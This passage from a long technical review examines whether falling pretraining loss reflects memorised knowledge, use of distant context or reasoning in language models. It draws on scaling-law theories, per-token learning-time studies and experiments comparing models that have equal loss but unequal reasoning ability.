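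### Ever longer context

Francesco Cagnetta, Allan Raventós and colleagues explain the same power law in terms of distance within the text. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, they use two properties of the text to predict how fast loss falls as training data increases.

One property is how much each additional token of context helps predict the next token. Let H_n be the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it. As n grows, H_n approaches a limit, and the gap between H_n and that limit shrinks in proportion to n^−γ. The other property is how strongly tokens n positions apart are correlated. For any two tokens in the vocabulary, one can compare how often the second occurs n positions after the first with how often this would happen by chance. The strongest such correlation shrinks in proportion to n^−β.

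A model has to detect these correlations in a limited amount of text. In P tokens of training data, counts fluctuate at random by an amount proportional to 1/√P. A correlation at distance n stands out from this noise only if n^−β is larger than 1/√P, leaving constants aside. The longest usable distance is therefore

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

If a model quickly learns to make good use of all the text within that distance, its excess loss comes mainly from what lies beyond it:

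excess loss ∝ (n*)^−γ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, the collection of machine-written children's stories, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (entropy) | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β (correlations) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Longer context needed to halve excess loss | 8 times | 14 times |
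| More data needed to halve excess loss | 42 times | 140 times |

The last two rows follow from the exponents. They measured β by counting pairs of tokens. There are far too many possible contexts to measure γ by counting, so they trained models on as much text as they had and measured how the loss fell with the number of preceding tokens. Several kinds of transformer gave similar values, as did other kinds of model, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

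They then trained models on different amounts of data and compared the slope of the loss curve with the prediction. The estimated ranges overlapped for up to ten of the first twelve points on TinyStories and for all eight on WikiText. In a more demanding test, they plotted a separate loss curve for each context length. The curves differed widely, but they roughly coincided after rescaling with γ and β. Moving either exponent far from its measured value broke the match. For a Llama-style model on TinyStories, however, a lower β worked better.

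This is an impressive result for a formula with no adjustable constants in the exponent. The prediction still depends partly on trained models, because γ comes from the losses of models of the same kinds. The WikiText figure also has a wide margin of ±0.025. It depends on Cagnetta and colleagues' choice to use the slope that the correlations follow up to about 32 tokens, rather than the different slope they follow after that.

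They chose it because their models could not use much more. Even with the most data, the usable distance was a few tens of tokens, so the tests cover a span of about a few sentences. If the correlations kept the same slope, the WikiText exponent implies that a usable context a thousand times longer would take about 440,000 times as much data. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens.

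### What the theories imply about the last tenths of a nat

The two theories differ on which errors a well-trained model still makes. Under the rarity theory, some of the errors should be on tokens that anyone who knew an obscure name or idiom could predict from the previous few words. Under the distance theory, the model should already predict such tokens about as well as possible, and the remaining errors should be on tokens that depend on much earlier text.

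Scheibner and colleagues' findings, described earlier, support both theories. The differences they found between models at short range fit the quanta model. The short-range loss of the model they trained themselves settled early, which fits the context theory. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories and found that errors with up to twelve tokens of context shrank faster with more data than the overall loss did. But simple children's stories contain few obscure names, so rarity should matter least in them. Both theories could be partly right, since a fact can be both rare and far back in the text.

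Neither theory implies that a language model must represent latent state to reach a very low loss. In the quanta model, a stored fact and an inference count in the same way. In the context theory, distant text can help by supplying a name to copy or revealing the topic, and the language model can use either without representing what is happening in the story.

The context theory may leave out the errors that matter most here. To say how many coins are in the jar, a model has to combine several nearby numbers. Failing to do so is an error in using nearby text, and the theory assumes such errors disappear quickly. The check on TinyStories can't rule out that some remain. For each context length, Cagnetta and colleagues chose the limiting loss that, once subtracted, left the curve closest to a power law. Like the floor in the Chinchilla fit, that limit would include the loss from any inference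 at which all their models failed.

The theory is also limited by its use of correlations between two tokens to determine when distant text becomes useful. A fact about a situation can depend on a combination of tokens, none of which predicts anything by itself, as in the parity task. Cagnetta and colleagues note that in artificial languages with a hidden hierarchy, a different kind of network can learn from less data than pair correlations would seem to require. It is unknown whether anything similar is possible with natural language.

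### Rare tasks that small models do not keep

The context theory deals only with the amount of data. In the quanta model, a language model's size matters too, because a small one runs out of capacity before it learns the rarer skills, however much data it gets. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that small models fail at rare tasks however long they train, because common tasks take up the capacity that the rare ones need.

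Huang and colleagues begin with the scaling law. With unlimited data, the data term disappears but the model-size term remains. Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla's loss, no matter how much text it was trained on. This conclusion depends on the formula holding far outside the range of the data it was fitted to, and they treat it only as motivation.

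Their main analysis uses a mixture of artificial regression tasks, in which a model predicts numbers from other numbers. Each task has many features, some more important than others. Huang and colleagues prove that the best model with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility, where

utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature.

Suppose the importance of a task's features falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, as in their experiments, and that one task makes up half of the examples and another 0.25 per cent. The first feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.0025, and the fourteenth feature of the common task has a utility of 0.5/196, or 0.00255. A model therefore learns fourteen features of the common task before it learns any of the rare one. It can keep improving at a task it already does well while failing completely at another. In the quanta model, by contrast,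 a skill is complete once it has been learned.

Huang and colleagues also studied how the crowding out happens during training. They withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps, then gave the model all the missed examples in one batch, which kept the total number of examples the same. Small models learned a little from each batch but lost it while training on the common tasks. Larger models retained enough to build on when the next batch came. A large model soon learns most of what it can from the common tasks, so further training on them changes its parameters only slightly and does less damage to what it has learned about rare ones.

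They then tested this on language models from the open OLMo family, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two invented tasks into the text, each using 100 randomly chosen tokens. One task is to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other is a form of clock arithmetic. The examples appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 per training batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions, and they also did well on pairs they had not seen, so they had not just memorised the examples. Grouping the examples into spaced-out bursts made learning worse here too. Updates from ordinary text often happened to push the 20-million-parameter model in the direction that matters for the comparison task, but they almost never did this in the billion-parameter model.

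The comparison task is more relevant to world models than anything in the two theories. No example states the order of the 100 tokens, yet models that learned the task represented them internally along a single line. However, the order never changes, so a model that learns it has inferred a lasting fact about its training data and doesn't need to update anything as it processes text.

The experiments also don't establish that small models would keep failing however long they were trained. Training ten times as long made no difference in the regression tasks, but the OLMo runs ended after about 50,000 steps, and Huang and colleagues did not test models trained on far more data than usual. They suggest that making a task more frequent may be a more efficient way to teach it than making the model larger.

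If they are right, the loss that only a larger model can remove comes from rare or complex tasks. Complexity makes some difference here, unlike in the simple quanta model, but a complex task is just one that needs many features, so a long list of unrelated facts would count as complex. But their result weakens Karpathy's contrast between memory work and cognitive work. The larger OLMo models found the general rule partly because they retained individual examples for longer, so better memory may be one way a model learns to reason about rare situations.

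### Giving rare skills more weight

In all of this work, rare skills come late because they have little weight in an average over tokens. A post on the Alignment Forum, *grouped loss may disfavor discontinuous capabilities*, proposes changing that. It would sort training examples into groups by the ability they call for, such as arithmetic or reading a data format, and minimise

L = sum over groups of (average loss in the group)².

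Averaging within each group keeps common skills from counting more than rare ones. Squaring the averages then gives the most weight to whatever the model does worst. If the losses of two groups are 3 and 1, lowering the first by 0.1 reduces the total by 0.59, while lowering the second by 0.1 reduces it by only 0.19. Training would therefore do little to perfect a model's poetry while it still could not multiply. Abilities should develop at similar rates, and fewer should appear suddenly. This is meant to improve safety, since developers could more easily notice a dangerous ability that grew gradually.

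The post reports no experiments. The proposal also requires someone to define the groups, so an ability that nobody foresaw would not have one. The post suggests forming groups automatically from examples that would change the model's parameters in similar ways, much as Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta, but gives no principled way to choose the number of groups. The method would also give too much weight to groups with high irreducible loss. A group of coin-toss results, for example, would keep a high loss and a large weight forever, although the model had nothing left to learn there. To avoid this, the method would need to use excess loss, the part above the irreducible minimum, which nobody can measure on ordinary text.

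A commenter raised a deeper objection, citing experiments by Chan and colleagues (2022) in which transformers became able to learn new tasks from examples in their prompt when the training data, like natural language, had many rare classes and items that came in clusters. Evening out the frequencies might therefore produce a model with the same or lower average loss but without this ability. The commenter guessed that further training on ordinary text might then quickly restore the ability, in which case the grouped loss would only have hidden it. The post's author agreed that this would make the method a brittle safeguard.

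## Which predictions improve late in training and at larger scale

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can compare a token's loss across checkpoints, or across models of different sizes, to see when its prediction improved. The quanta model implies that late improvements are on tokens whose prediction requires rare skills, and the context theory implies that they are on tokens that depend on distant text. If Branwen is right, predicting many of these tokens should also require reasoning.

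### Fitting a step to each token's loss

The most detailed study of this kind is *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It uses more than 110 training runs on a mixture of Chinese and English web text, books, papers, mathematics and code.

| What varied | Runs | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of training | a few | 1.5 billion | up to 300 billion |
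| Amount of data | 50 | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion |
| Size of model | 60 | about 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion |

The largest models were not trained the longest. By the corrected Chinchilla fit, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens is about 0.44 nats above the floor, and one with 6 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens is about 0.65 nats above it, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla. The comparison is rough because the training data differ, but the tokens these models learn late are probably not the last ones a better model would learn.

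For each token in a fixed set of held-out text, Wang and colleagues recorded the loss at every checkpoint and fitted an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

loss at step t ≈ final loss + drop × [1 − σ(s × (t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The curve is flat at the higher level long before step τ and flat at the lower level long after it. Half of the drop has happened by τ, so Wang and colleagues call τ the token's learning time. The drop is sharper when s is larger, and its middle 80 per cent takes 4.4/s steps. For the other two sets of runs, t is the amount of data or the size of the model.

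The speed at which a token's loss falls is then a pulse centred on τ, and the speed at which the average loss falls is the average of all the pulses. Wang and colleagues replaced every token's pulse with the same average pulse, g, so that the tokens differed only in when they were learned:

speed of fall at step t ≈ average over tokens of g(t − τ).

The result closely matched the measured speed in all three sets of runs. In smaller tests with a 19-million-parameter model and different combinations of training data and tokenisers, it explained 96 to 99 per cent of the variation in speed. The learning times roughly follow a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later.

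This match is partly guaranteed, because if a curve fits each token's loss well, the average of the curves must fit the average loss. It is more informative that the match holds even when the size and sharpness of individual drops are ignored. The loss curve flattens mainly because fewer tokens are being learned, rather than because each drop gets smaller. But a sigmoid can be broad or narrow, so a good fit doesn't show that learning is sudden. A sigmoid also allows only one drop per token, whereas Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes.

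Wang and colleagues suggest that the loss on a token drops when the model learns the last of the regularities needed to predict it. Regularities that combine many simpler ones are more numerous than simple ones, but each occurs less often, which could produce the power law. They do not test this explanation on real text.

### Code, rare tokens and long contexts

Wang and colleagues averaged the learning times of tokens from different kinds of text to find out what models learn late. Models learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages early. The table shows the order for seven kinds of text and the median drop in loss.

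| Kind of text | When learned, on average | Median drop in loss |
|---|---|---|
| General web | early | 0.815 |
| Mathematics | middle | 0.803 |
| Knowledge, English | middle | 0.792 |
| Knowledge, Chinese | middle | 0.829 |
| Questions and answers, English | late | 0.796 |
| Reasoning | late | 0.806 |
| Code | latest | 0.855 |

They also sorted tokens by frequency and found that models learned rare tokens later than common ones. They then measured how much preceding text the model needed to get 90 per cent of the way to its performance with the full context. The average learning time rose steadily with this length and was highest for tokens that needed more than 256 tokens of context.

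These results fit both the quanta model and the context theory, but they can't show which one is right, because Wang and colleagues looked at each factor separately and the factors overlap heavily. For example, a programmer may invent a variable name, define it at the top of a file and use it again 300 tokens later. The repeated name is rare, needs a long context and occurs in code, yet a model can predict it by copying. A model may also learn a kind of text late because it makes up a small share of the training data. Separating these explanations would require comparing tokens that differ in only one factor.

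Models learn reasoning text late, but this is weaker evidence for Branwen's view than it seems, because most tokens in such text do not require reasoning. In the sentence "The angles add up to 180 degrees, so the third angle is 50 degrees," predicting "50" requires a calculation from the other two angles, but the final "degrees" is obvious from the wording. An average over the whole sentence mostly reflects tokens like the final "degrees".

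The median drops are also very similar. If they are in nats, the typical drop multiplies the probability of the right token by about 2.3 in every kind of text. The loss on a typical late token in reasoning text therefore falls no more than the loss on a typical early token in a web page. However, the median would not change if one token in a hundred required an inference and its loss fell by several nats.

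### Arithmetic with a known number of steps

Wang and colleagues used synthetic data to separate the difficulty of a calculation from how often the training data require it. They trained a small transformer on 51.2 million arithmetic expressions that combine addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 23. Expressions ranged in length from 1 to 10, and longer ones took more operations. Only the final answer counted towards the loss. The intermediate results never appeared in the text, so they are a simple form of latent state.

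In the first version, expressions of every length were equally common. The loss on a typical answer stayed near 3.1 nats, the loss from guessing among 23 numbers, and then dropped towards zero. The model learned short expressions first and long ones last, and the longest remained much harder throughout training. It could not have memorised many of the long ones, because there are more than 10^19 possible expressions with ten operations and the test used expressions that were not in the training data.

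This is good evidence that a model can learn a prediction late because the prediction takes more steps, even when all types of problem are equally common. It doesn't show that the number of steps matters more than frequency, because the second version made short expressions the most common. The order of learning was much the same in both versions, with a correlation of 0.87. A stronger test would make the longest expressions the most common.

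Wang and colleagues also tested how much the model gained from examples it had not yet learned. They resumed training from three checkpoints for 10,000 steps, replacing the correct answers in 5 per cent of the data with wrong ones. When they did this to examples that the original run never learned, the loss on held-out expressions hardly changed. Although each of these examples had one exact answer, the right answer helped the model at that stage no more than a random one. Giving more weight to examples that the model was about to learn made training reach the same loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. In real text, where the method could only select whole passages, the gain was 11 per cent.

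The result is relevant to Branwen's worry that the signal from logical reasoning might be too faint to learn from. A model may learn almost nothing from text that requires a long chain of inference until it has mastered shorter chains, so such text would be effectively random for the model during much of its training.

### Predictions that get worse while others get better

Even in ordinary training, the loss on many tokens does not fall. In *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued training an open model with 1.1 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens from web pages about mathematics. They sorted about 320,000 held-out tokens by how the loss on each changed. The loss stayed low for 51 per cent of tokens, stayed high for 11 per cent, fell noticeably for 26 per cent and rose for 12 per cent. The model had already been pretrained on more general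 text, so the shares could be different for a model trained from scratch.

Lin and colleagues think the 11 per cent of tokens with persistently high loss are probably unpredictable, and they found a lot of noise among the ones they inspected. But in the arithmetic experiment, examples with exact answers also had high loss until the model learned to solve them. The 11 per cent could therefore include proof steps that a better model would predict.

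They used their findings to train a model, Rho-1, on only some of the tokens. A reference model, trained on selected mathematical text, first scored every token. Rho-1 then trained on the 60 per cent of tokens where its own loss exceeded the reference model's by the most. Its average accuracy on nine sets of test questions was 38.1 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent after ordinary training on the same pages. It is unclear how much of this gain came from skipping useless tokens, because the reference model had learned from worked problems, some written by GPT models, and its scores therefore also favoured tokens that resembled the test questions.

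Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues think the average loss falls so slowly for most of training because of conflict between tokens. For *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025), they trained models with 14 to 472 million parameters and also examined two larger OLMo models. After roughly 4,000 to 6,000 steps, each model's loss abruptly began to fall more slowly, a change they call loss deceleration. The last column of the table is derived from the slopes they measured.

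| Parameters | Loss at the slowdown | Final loss | Fall in loss per doubling of training after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 4.05 | 3.88 | 0.9% |
| 472 million | 3.16 | 2.80 | 2.4% |
| 1 billion (OLMo) | 2.86 | 2.40 | 2.3% |
| 7 billion (OLMo) | 2.64 | 2.03 | 3.6% |

The slowdown has two possible causes. The losses of individual tokens could be changing less, or the changes could be cancelling out. Mircea and colleagues measure the second with

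cancellation = 1 − |sum of the changes| / sum of the |changes|.

If the loss on one token falls by 1 nat and the loss on another rises by 0.9, the net change is 0.1 nats out of a total of 1.9, so the cancellation is 1 − 0.1/1.9, or 0.95. During the slowdown, the average size of the changes fell from about 0.75 to 0.5, which by itself would slow overall progress by a factor of 1.5. Cancellation rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which slows it by a factor of ten. By the later figures, each time the length of training doubles, improvements on some tokens lower the average loss by 0.26 nats and setbacks on others raise it by 0.24.

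The cancellation happens because a model learns from many tokens at once. For each token, some change to the model's parameters would lower the loss, and training makes roughly the average of these changes. Early on, the same change lowers the loss on many tokens, for example by giving common words a higher probability. Later, the changes for different tokens increasingly oppose each other, so a step that lowers the loss on some tokens raises it on others. Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning. They found that larger models have more parameters on which these changes conflict less, which may be why their loss keeps falling faster after the slowdown.

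Cancellation can occur even when a model loses no skill. When the earlier model, which expected heads with a probability of 0.8, learns that the coin is fair, its loss rises by 0.47 nats on each flip that lands heads and falls by 0.92 nats on each that lands tails. The cancellation is 0.68, although the model has only improved. The same happens wherever a text could continue in several ways, because the probabilities of the continuations must add up to one. Some cancellation probably does reflect a conflict between skills, since Huang and colleagues found that small models lost what they had learned about rare tasks while training on common ones.

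If a model became better at following a story and slightly worse at predicting surnames, the two changes could nearly cancel in the average loss. The measure of cancellation treats all tokens alike, so it can't show whether this happens.

### The case that late gains are largely knowledge

If most compression is memory work, as Karpathy thinks, a model should learn common phrases first and then increasingly rare words and facts. There is good evidence that common phrases come first. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. It compared the probability each model gave a word with the word's overall frequency and with the predictions of n-gram models of up to five words.

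In every model, predictions first came to resemble the overall frequencies of words, then those of two-word sequences, then those of longer ones. As the resemblance to the frequencies of longer sequences grew, the resemblance to those of shorter ones declined, especially in larger models. Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions.

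That leaves little variation for anything else to explain, but the choice of test words is partly why the figure is so high. The words came from single sentences, so a model could not use facts from an earlier page. The sentences also had no capital letters after the first word, which excludes most names. Finally, the 98 per cent is a share of the variation in probability across all words, and much of that variation is the difference between common and rare words.

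Models with different architectures can make highly correlated predictions and still differ greatly in a particular ability. From step 80 on, the predictions of a transformer, an RWKV model and a third kind of model had correlations of at least 0.93. Yet Arora and colleagues found that an RWKV model was far worse than a transformer at recalling names from earlier in a text. Reasoning about a situation, like recall, could matter for so few words that it hardly affects the overall correlation.

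Most of the evidence about rare words comes from the reading research mentioned earlier, which uses a model's loss on each word to predict how long people take to read it. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) traced larger models' worse predictions of reading times mainly to rare words, which those models predict much better than readers do. Oh and colleagues tested four families of models on four collections of English texts and sorted the words into five equal groups by frequency. Larger models' advantage over smaller ones in predicting words was greatest in the rarest group.

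Oh and colleagues also followed the Pythia models through training. For the first 256 steps, the models mostly learned to predict frequent words. Up to step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, model size made little difference. From step 2,000 on, larger models predicted better than smaller ones, and by the end of training the difference was largest for the rarest words.

Predicting a rare word does not always depend on stored knowledge, however. A model might predict "strychnine" because it has stored a fact about poisons, because the word appeared a page earlier, or because it has inferred how the victim died. Oh and colleagues shortened the context to 49, 24 and 9 tokens to find the source of larger models' advantage. Predictions of rare words worsened in every model but worsened most in the larger ones, so larger models make more use of earlier text. Larger models also had stronger associations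 between rare words and the few words just before them. The greater use of earlier text could reflect recall, topic or inference, while the stronger associations are consistent with stored facts and phrases. Some advantage on rare words is also expected whatever the models learn, because predictions of common words have little room to improve.

A study of Chinese readers shows that reading times are an unreliable guide to which predictions improve. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of Chinese. Larger models predicted reading times better for a detective novel, but mostly worse for news reports and encyclopedia-style passages. The novel was a translation of an Agatha Christie book that Oh and colleagues had used in English, where larger models predicted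 reading times worse.

Zhu and colleagues tested a related explanation rather than the rare-word one, namely that readers' expectations resemble short n-grams and that models move away from these as they learn. The largest model's resemblance to three-word sequences fell by the same amount for the novel and the news reports, but its ability to predict total reading time fell from its peak by 3 per cent on the novel and 24 per cent on the news. The finding that larger models predict rare English words better doesn't depend on any of this, because Oh and colleagues measured it directly from the models' losses.

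*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang et al., 2025) gives a theoretical reason for models to learn ever rarer facts. Like epiplexity, its theory divides a compressed text into a program, here the trained model, and the text encoded with that program's help. As in the quanta model, a model with limited capacity learns the most useful patterns first: syntax, which helps with every sentence, then common facts, then rarer ones. Anything that doesn't fit stays in the encoded text, as if it were noise.

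To make this precise, they assume that each sentence expresses one fact, using a randomly chosen form of words. A few facts are very common and most are rare, and new ones keep appearing as the text grows. With N sentences of training data, the excess loss per sentence is then at most about

C₁/N^(1−α) + C₂/N.

The first term is the excess loss from knowledge, and the second is the excess loss from syntax. C₁ and C₂ are constants, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how quickly new facts appear. If α is 0.5, a hundred times as much data shrinks the syntax term a hundredfold but the knowledge term only tenfold. With enough data, almost all of the remaining excess loss comes from the knowledge term.

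Pan and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data about individuals, some of whom appeared far more often than others. As they increased model size, the loss on the most common facts fell first. Small models failed to learn facts below a certain frequency however long they trained, even facts they had seen many times.

The theory explains how late gains could come entirely from learning facts, but it can't show that they do. In the text it describes, no fact follows from any other and there are no events to keep track of, so a model can learn only syntax and facts. The experiment has the same limitation. It confirms that models learn facts in order of frequency, but it doesn't test how soon they would learn to reason if reasoning helped them predict the text.

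### Gains on tokens of middling difficulty

*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from ordinary text against the knowledge account. A model's parameters begin as small random numbers. Hang, Yao and colleagues made them much smaller than usual, reducing the typical size from 0.022 to 0.0005 for a layer with 2,048 inputs. Together with two adjustments to the architecture, this lowered the loss about as much as making the model 79 per cent larger.

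Hang and colleagues then compared the two kinds of model on 4 billion held-out tokens. Most predictions changed little or became slightly worse, but a minority improved substantially. The researchers sorted the tokens into ten groups by difficulty, measured as the average of the two models' losses. The improvement was greatest on moderately to highly difficult tokens and smaller on the very hardest. They describe the hardest tokens as mostly noisy fragments and rare symbols, and write that tokens of intermediate difficulty "demand contextual integration and reasoning".

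Hang and colleagues support this description with a single example, which they chose themselves. In a short derivation about a quadratic function, the model with smaller starting values gave higher probabilities to the derivative, the slope, the condition that the slope is zero, and the resulting critical point. All of these follow from earlier text, but such derivations appear in many textbooks, so a model could have learned the usual wording. One passage also can't show what is typical of hundreds of millions of tokens.

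The pattern across the ten groups isn't evidence of reasoning either. A model can't improve much on tokens it already predicts almost perfectly, or at all on random ones, so almost any kind of progress would be greatest in between, including better recall of footballers' birthplaces. The measure of improvement adds to this effect by giving very large gains, which are only possible on hard tokens, less weight than the loss does. It is the difference between the two probabilities divided by their average, which is close to the difference in nats when the change is small but can never exceed 2.

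Test results also give little reason to think that smaller initial weights help reasoning in particular. With them, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 2.7 to 7.6 per cent on school mathematics problems and from 8.8 to 13.0 per cent on trivia questions. Its score rose by only 1.3 percentage points on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, and barely changed on questions about social situations. The model seems to have improved at many tasks, as a larger model would.

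Hang and colleagues also cite changes in the parameters as evidence of reasoning. In the models with smaller starting values, the parameters first settled into a few simple patterns and later became more varied. They suggest that such a model first learns the fewest rules that fit the data, then more complicated ones. This would support Branwen's claim that training finds reasoning, but simple patterns in the parameters need not correspond to rules about the world and could instead reflect common word pairings, which are simple rules too.

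Checking the label would require hand-labelling like that described earlier. Readers would label a random sample of the tokens that improved most and a sample of equally difficult tokens that had not improved, without knowing which sample each token came from. If Hang and colleagues are right, inference should be more common among the tokens that improved most. The same method would work for tokens that models learn late, and Wang and colleagues have published the losses of a million tokens throughout training.

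## Models with equal loss and unequal reasoning

Researchers can also test, without labelling any tokens, whether loss determines what a model has learned. They train two models in different ways, choose a point where their pretraining losses are equal, and give both the same problems. If loss determined what a model had learned, the two would do equally well. The comparison is fair only if both losses are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

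### Evidence that equal loss means equal ability

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 transformers with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested three of them, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, about every 43 billion tokens during training runs of 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. This let them compare a small model late in training with a large one at an earlier stage. The twelve tests included trivia, reading comprehension, pronoun resolution, school mathematics and professional exams.

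On each test, the scores of all three models fell on a single curve when plotted against loss, regardless of model size. The final scores of 28 smaller models, trained separately on 33 to 500 billion tokens, also largely followed single curves. Most of the published results for Meta's LLaMA models did too, but early in training the largest one scored lower than smaller models with the same loss.

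On eight tests, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Du and colleagues replaced size with loss, calling an ability emergent if only models with a lower loss have it.

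Critics of emergence had argued that such thresholds come from scoring that gives no credit for nearly right answers. Du and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that models assigned to the right exam answers, and the threshold remained. They checked this only for the two exams, so the sudden start of improvement on GSM8K could still reflect small gains in reliability compounding over several steps.

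The thresholds fit Branwen's view that some abilities appear only once the loss is low. But all of Du and colleagues' own models had the same training data, tokeniser and basic architecture. Models trained the same way may learn things in much the same order, in which case the loss only measures how far along they are and may not predict what differently trained models can do. Du and colleagues caution that they did not consider fundamentally different designs, such as models that send each token through only part of the network.

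### Perfect prediction and hidden structure

Researchers can compare models almost at the lowest possible loss by using artificial text. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated text from sources whose true probabilities they could calculate. They trained masked language models, which predict a hidden token from the text on both sides of it. Models that reach the lowest possible loss all make the same predictions on such text, so they can differ only in how they represent it internally.

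One of the sources was a random grammar that builds each sentence as a tree of hidden symbols, with only the tokens at the bottom appearing in the text. After training, Liu and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to identify a hidden symbol from the model's internal representation of the sentence. This is close to a direct test of whether a model represents latent state. The table gives the classifier's accuracy for symbols at two places in the tree.

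| Predictor | Loss (lowest possible: 3.196) | First symbol | Second symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Transformer, training that also aimed to spoil later use | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of true probabilities has no excess loss, yet a linear classifier recovered the hidden symbols less accurately from it than from either transformer. A perfect predictor therefore need not represent latent state in a form that is easy to decode. It may still contain the information, because a linear classifier can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

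Among models with nearly the same loss, larger ones also did better, by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three kinds of artificial text. Accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling.

Liu and colleagues explain this by the flatness of a solution, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. They prove that, under certain assumptions, random noise in training moves a model that has reached the lowest loss towards flatter solutions with the same loss. They also analyse a very small transformer on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, one of which is hidden. The transformer can find the missing bracket by counting how many more there are of one kind than the other. It can also fit the answers with a large set of random features, which amounts to memorising them. Both solutions have zero loss, but the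 flattest solution uses counting, and only counting also works on strings whose brackets don't balance.

This supports Branwen's claim that training finds the rule instead of the lookup table, though only for one short rule. It is less informative about models of ordinary text. Du and colleagues point out that these effects are most pronounced near the lowest possible loss, and that large language models are generally far from it.

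### Growing a model by copying its middle

The first strong evidence from real language models came from a method for saving computation. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and training takes less computation while the stack is short. In *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2024) began with a few layers and repeatedly deepened the model by duplicating a block from the middle. They continued training after each duplication, so the copies could change. They trained the stacked models and the ordinary ones on the same 500 billion tokens in the same order.

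The table compares ordinary training with a version of stacking that was about 25 per cent faster. Closed-book questions ask for facts from memory, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. For the mathematics problems, the model had to write the correct calculation, and a program did the arithmetic.

| Model | Loss | Closed-book | Open-book | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
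| 1 billion parameters, ordinary | 1.996 | 13.2% | 33.3% | 23.5% |
| 1 billion, stacked | 2.009 | 11.7% | 36.3% | 29.0% |
| 2 billion, ordinary | 1.926 | 15.2% | 39.1% | 27.1% |
| 2 billion, stacked | 1.929 | 15.7% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
| 8 billion, ordinary | 1.841 | 21.1% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| 8 billion, stacked | 1.844 | 21.8% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

At 2 billion parameters, the losses differ by 0.003 and the mathematics scores by 11 percentage points. Closed-book scores hardly differ at the two larger sizes. TyDiQA has versions with and without the supporting passage, and stacking improved scores much more on the version with the passage. The stacked models' extra ability therefore seems to be in using the text they are given.

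The mathematics scores are noisy, however. When Saunshi and colleagues duplicated the last block instead of the middle one, two versions of the 1-billion-parameter model scored 23.5 and 17.3 per cent, and the version with the lower loss got the lower score. On the harder problems of GSM8K, both 2-billion-parameter models got 3.0 per cent right without a calculator and with only a few examples in the prompt. After further training on such problems, the stacked model reached 10.4 per cent and the ordinary one 5.3.

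Saunshi and colleagues also wrote artificial tasks that a model could not have memorised. In one, the model reads assignments such as "u=1; t=0; v=13; y=4" and must give the value of y. Harder versions define some variables in terms of others, so the model has to follow a chain. The stacked model's largest gains were on the version with no chain and on copying nonsense words, both of which need only associative recall. On chains of two links, both models were at chance. After training on just 64 examples, the stacked model was ahead by more than 20 percentage points on chains of one and two links.

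### Running the same layers repeatedly

Layers that start as copies remain similar, so a stacked model resembles one that runs the same layers several times. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) tested such looped models in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*. Running 12 layers twice takes about as much computation per token as running 24 different layers once, but the looped model has only half as many layer parameters for storing information.

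The first experiments used problems that need many steps and little knowledge. A single layer run once could not add 32 three-digit numbers at all. The same kind of layer run twelve times was right 99.6 per cent of the time, almost as often as a model with twelve different layers. For such a task, the number of steps a model can run in sequence matters far more than the number of parameters.

They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile. The artificial tasks in the last column are variable assignments like those above, with either no chain or a chain of one link.

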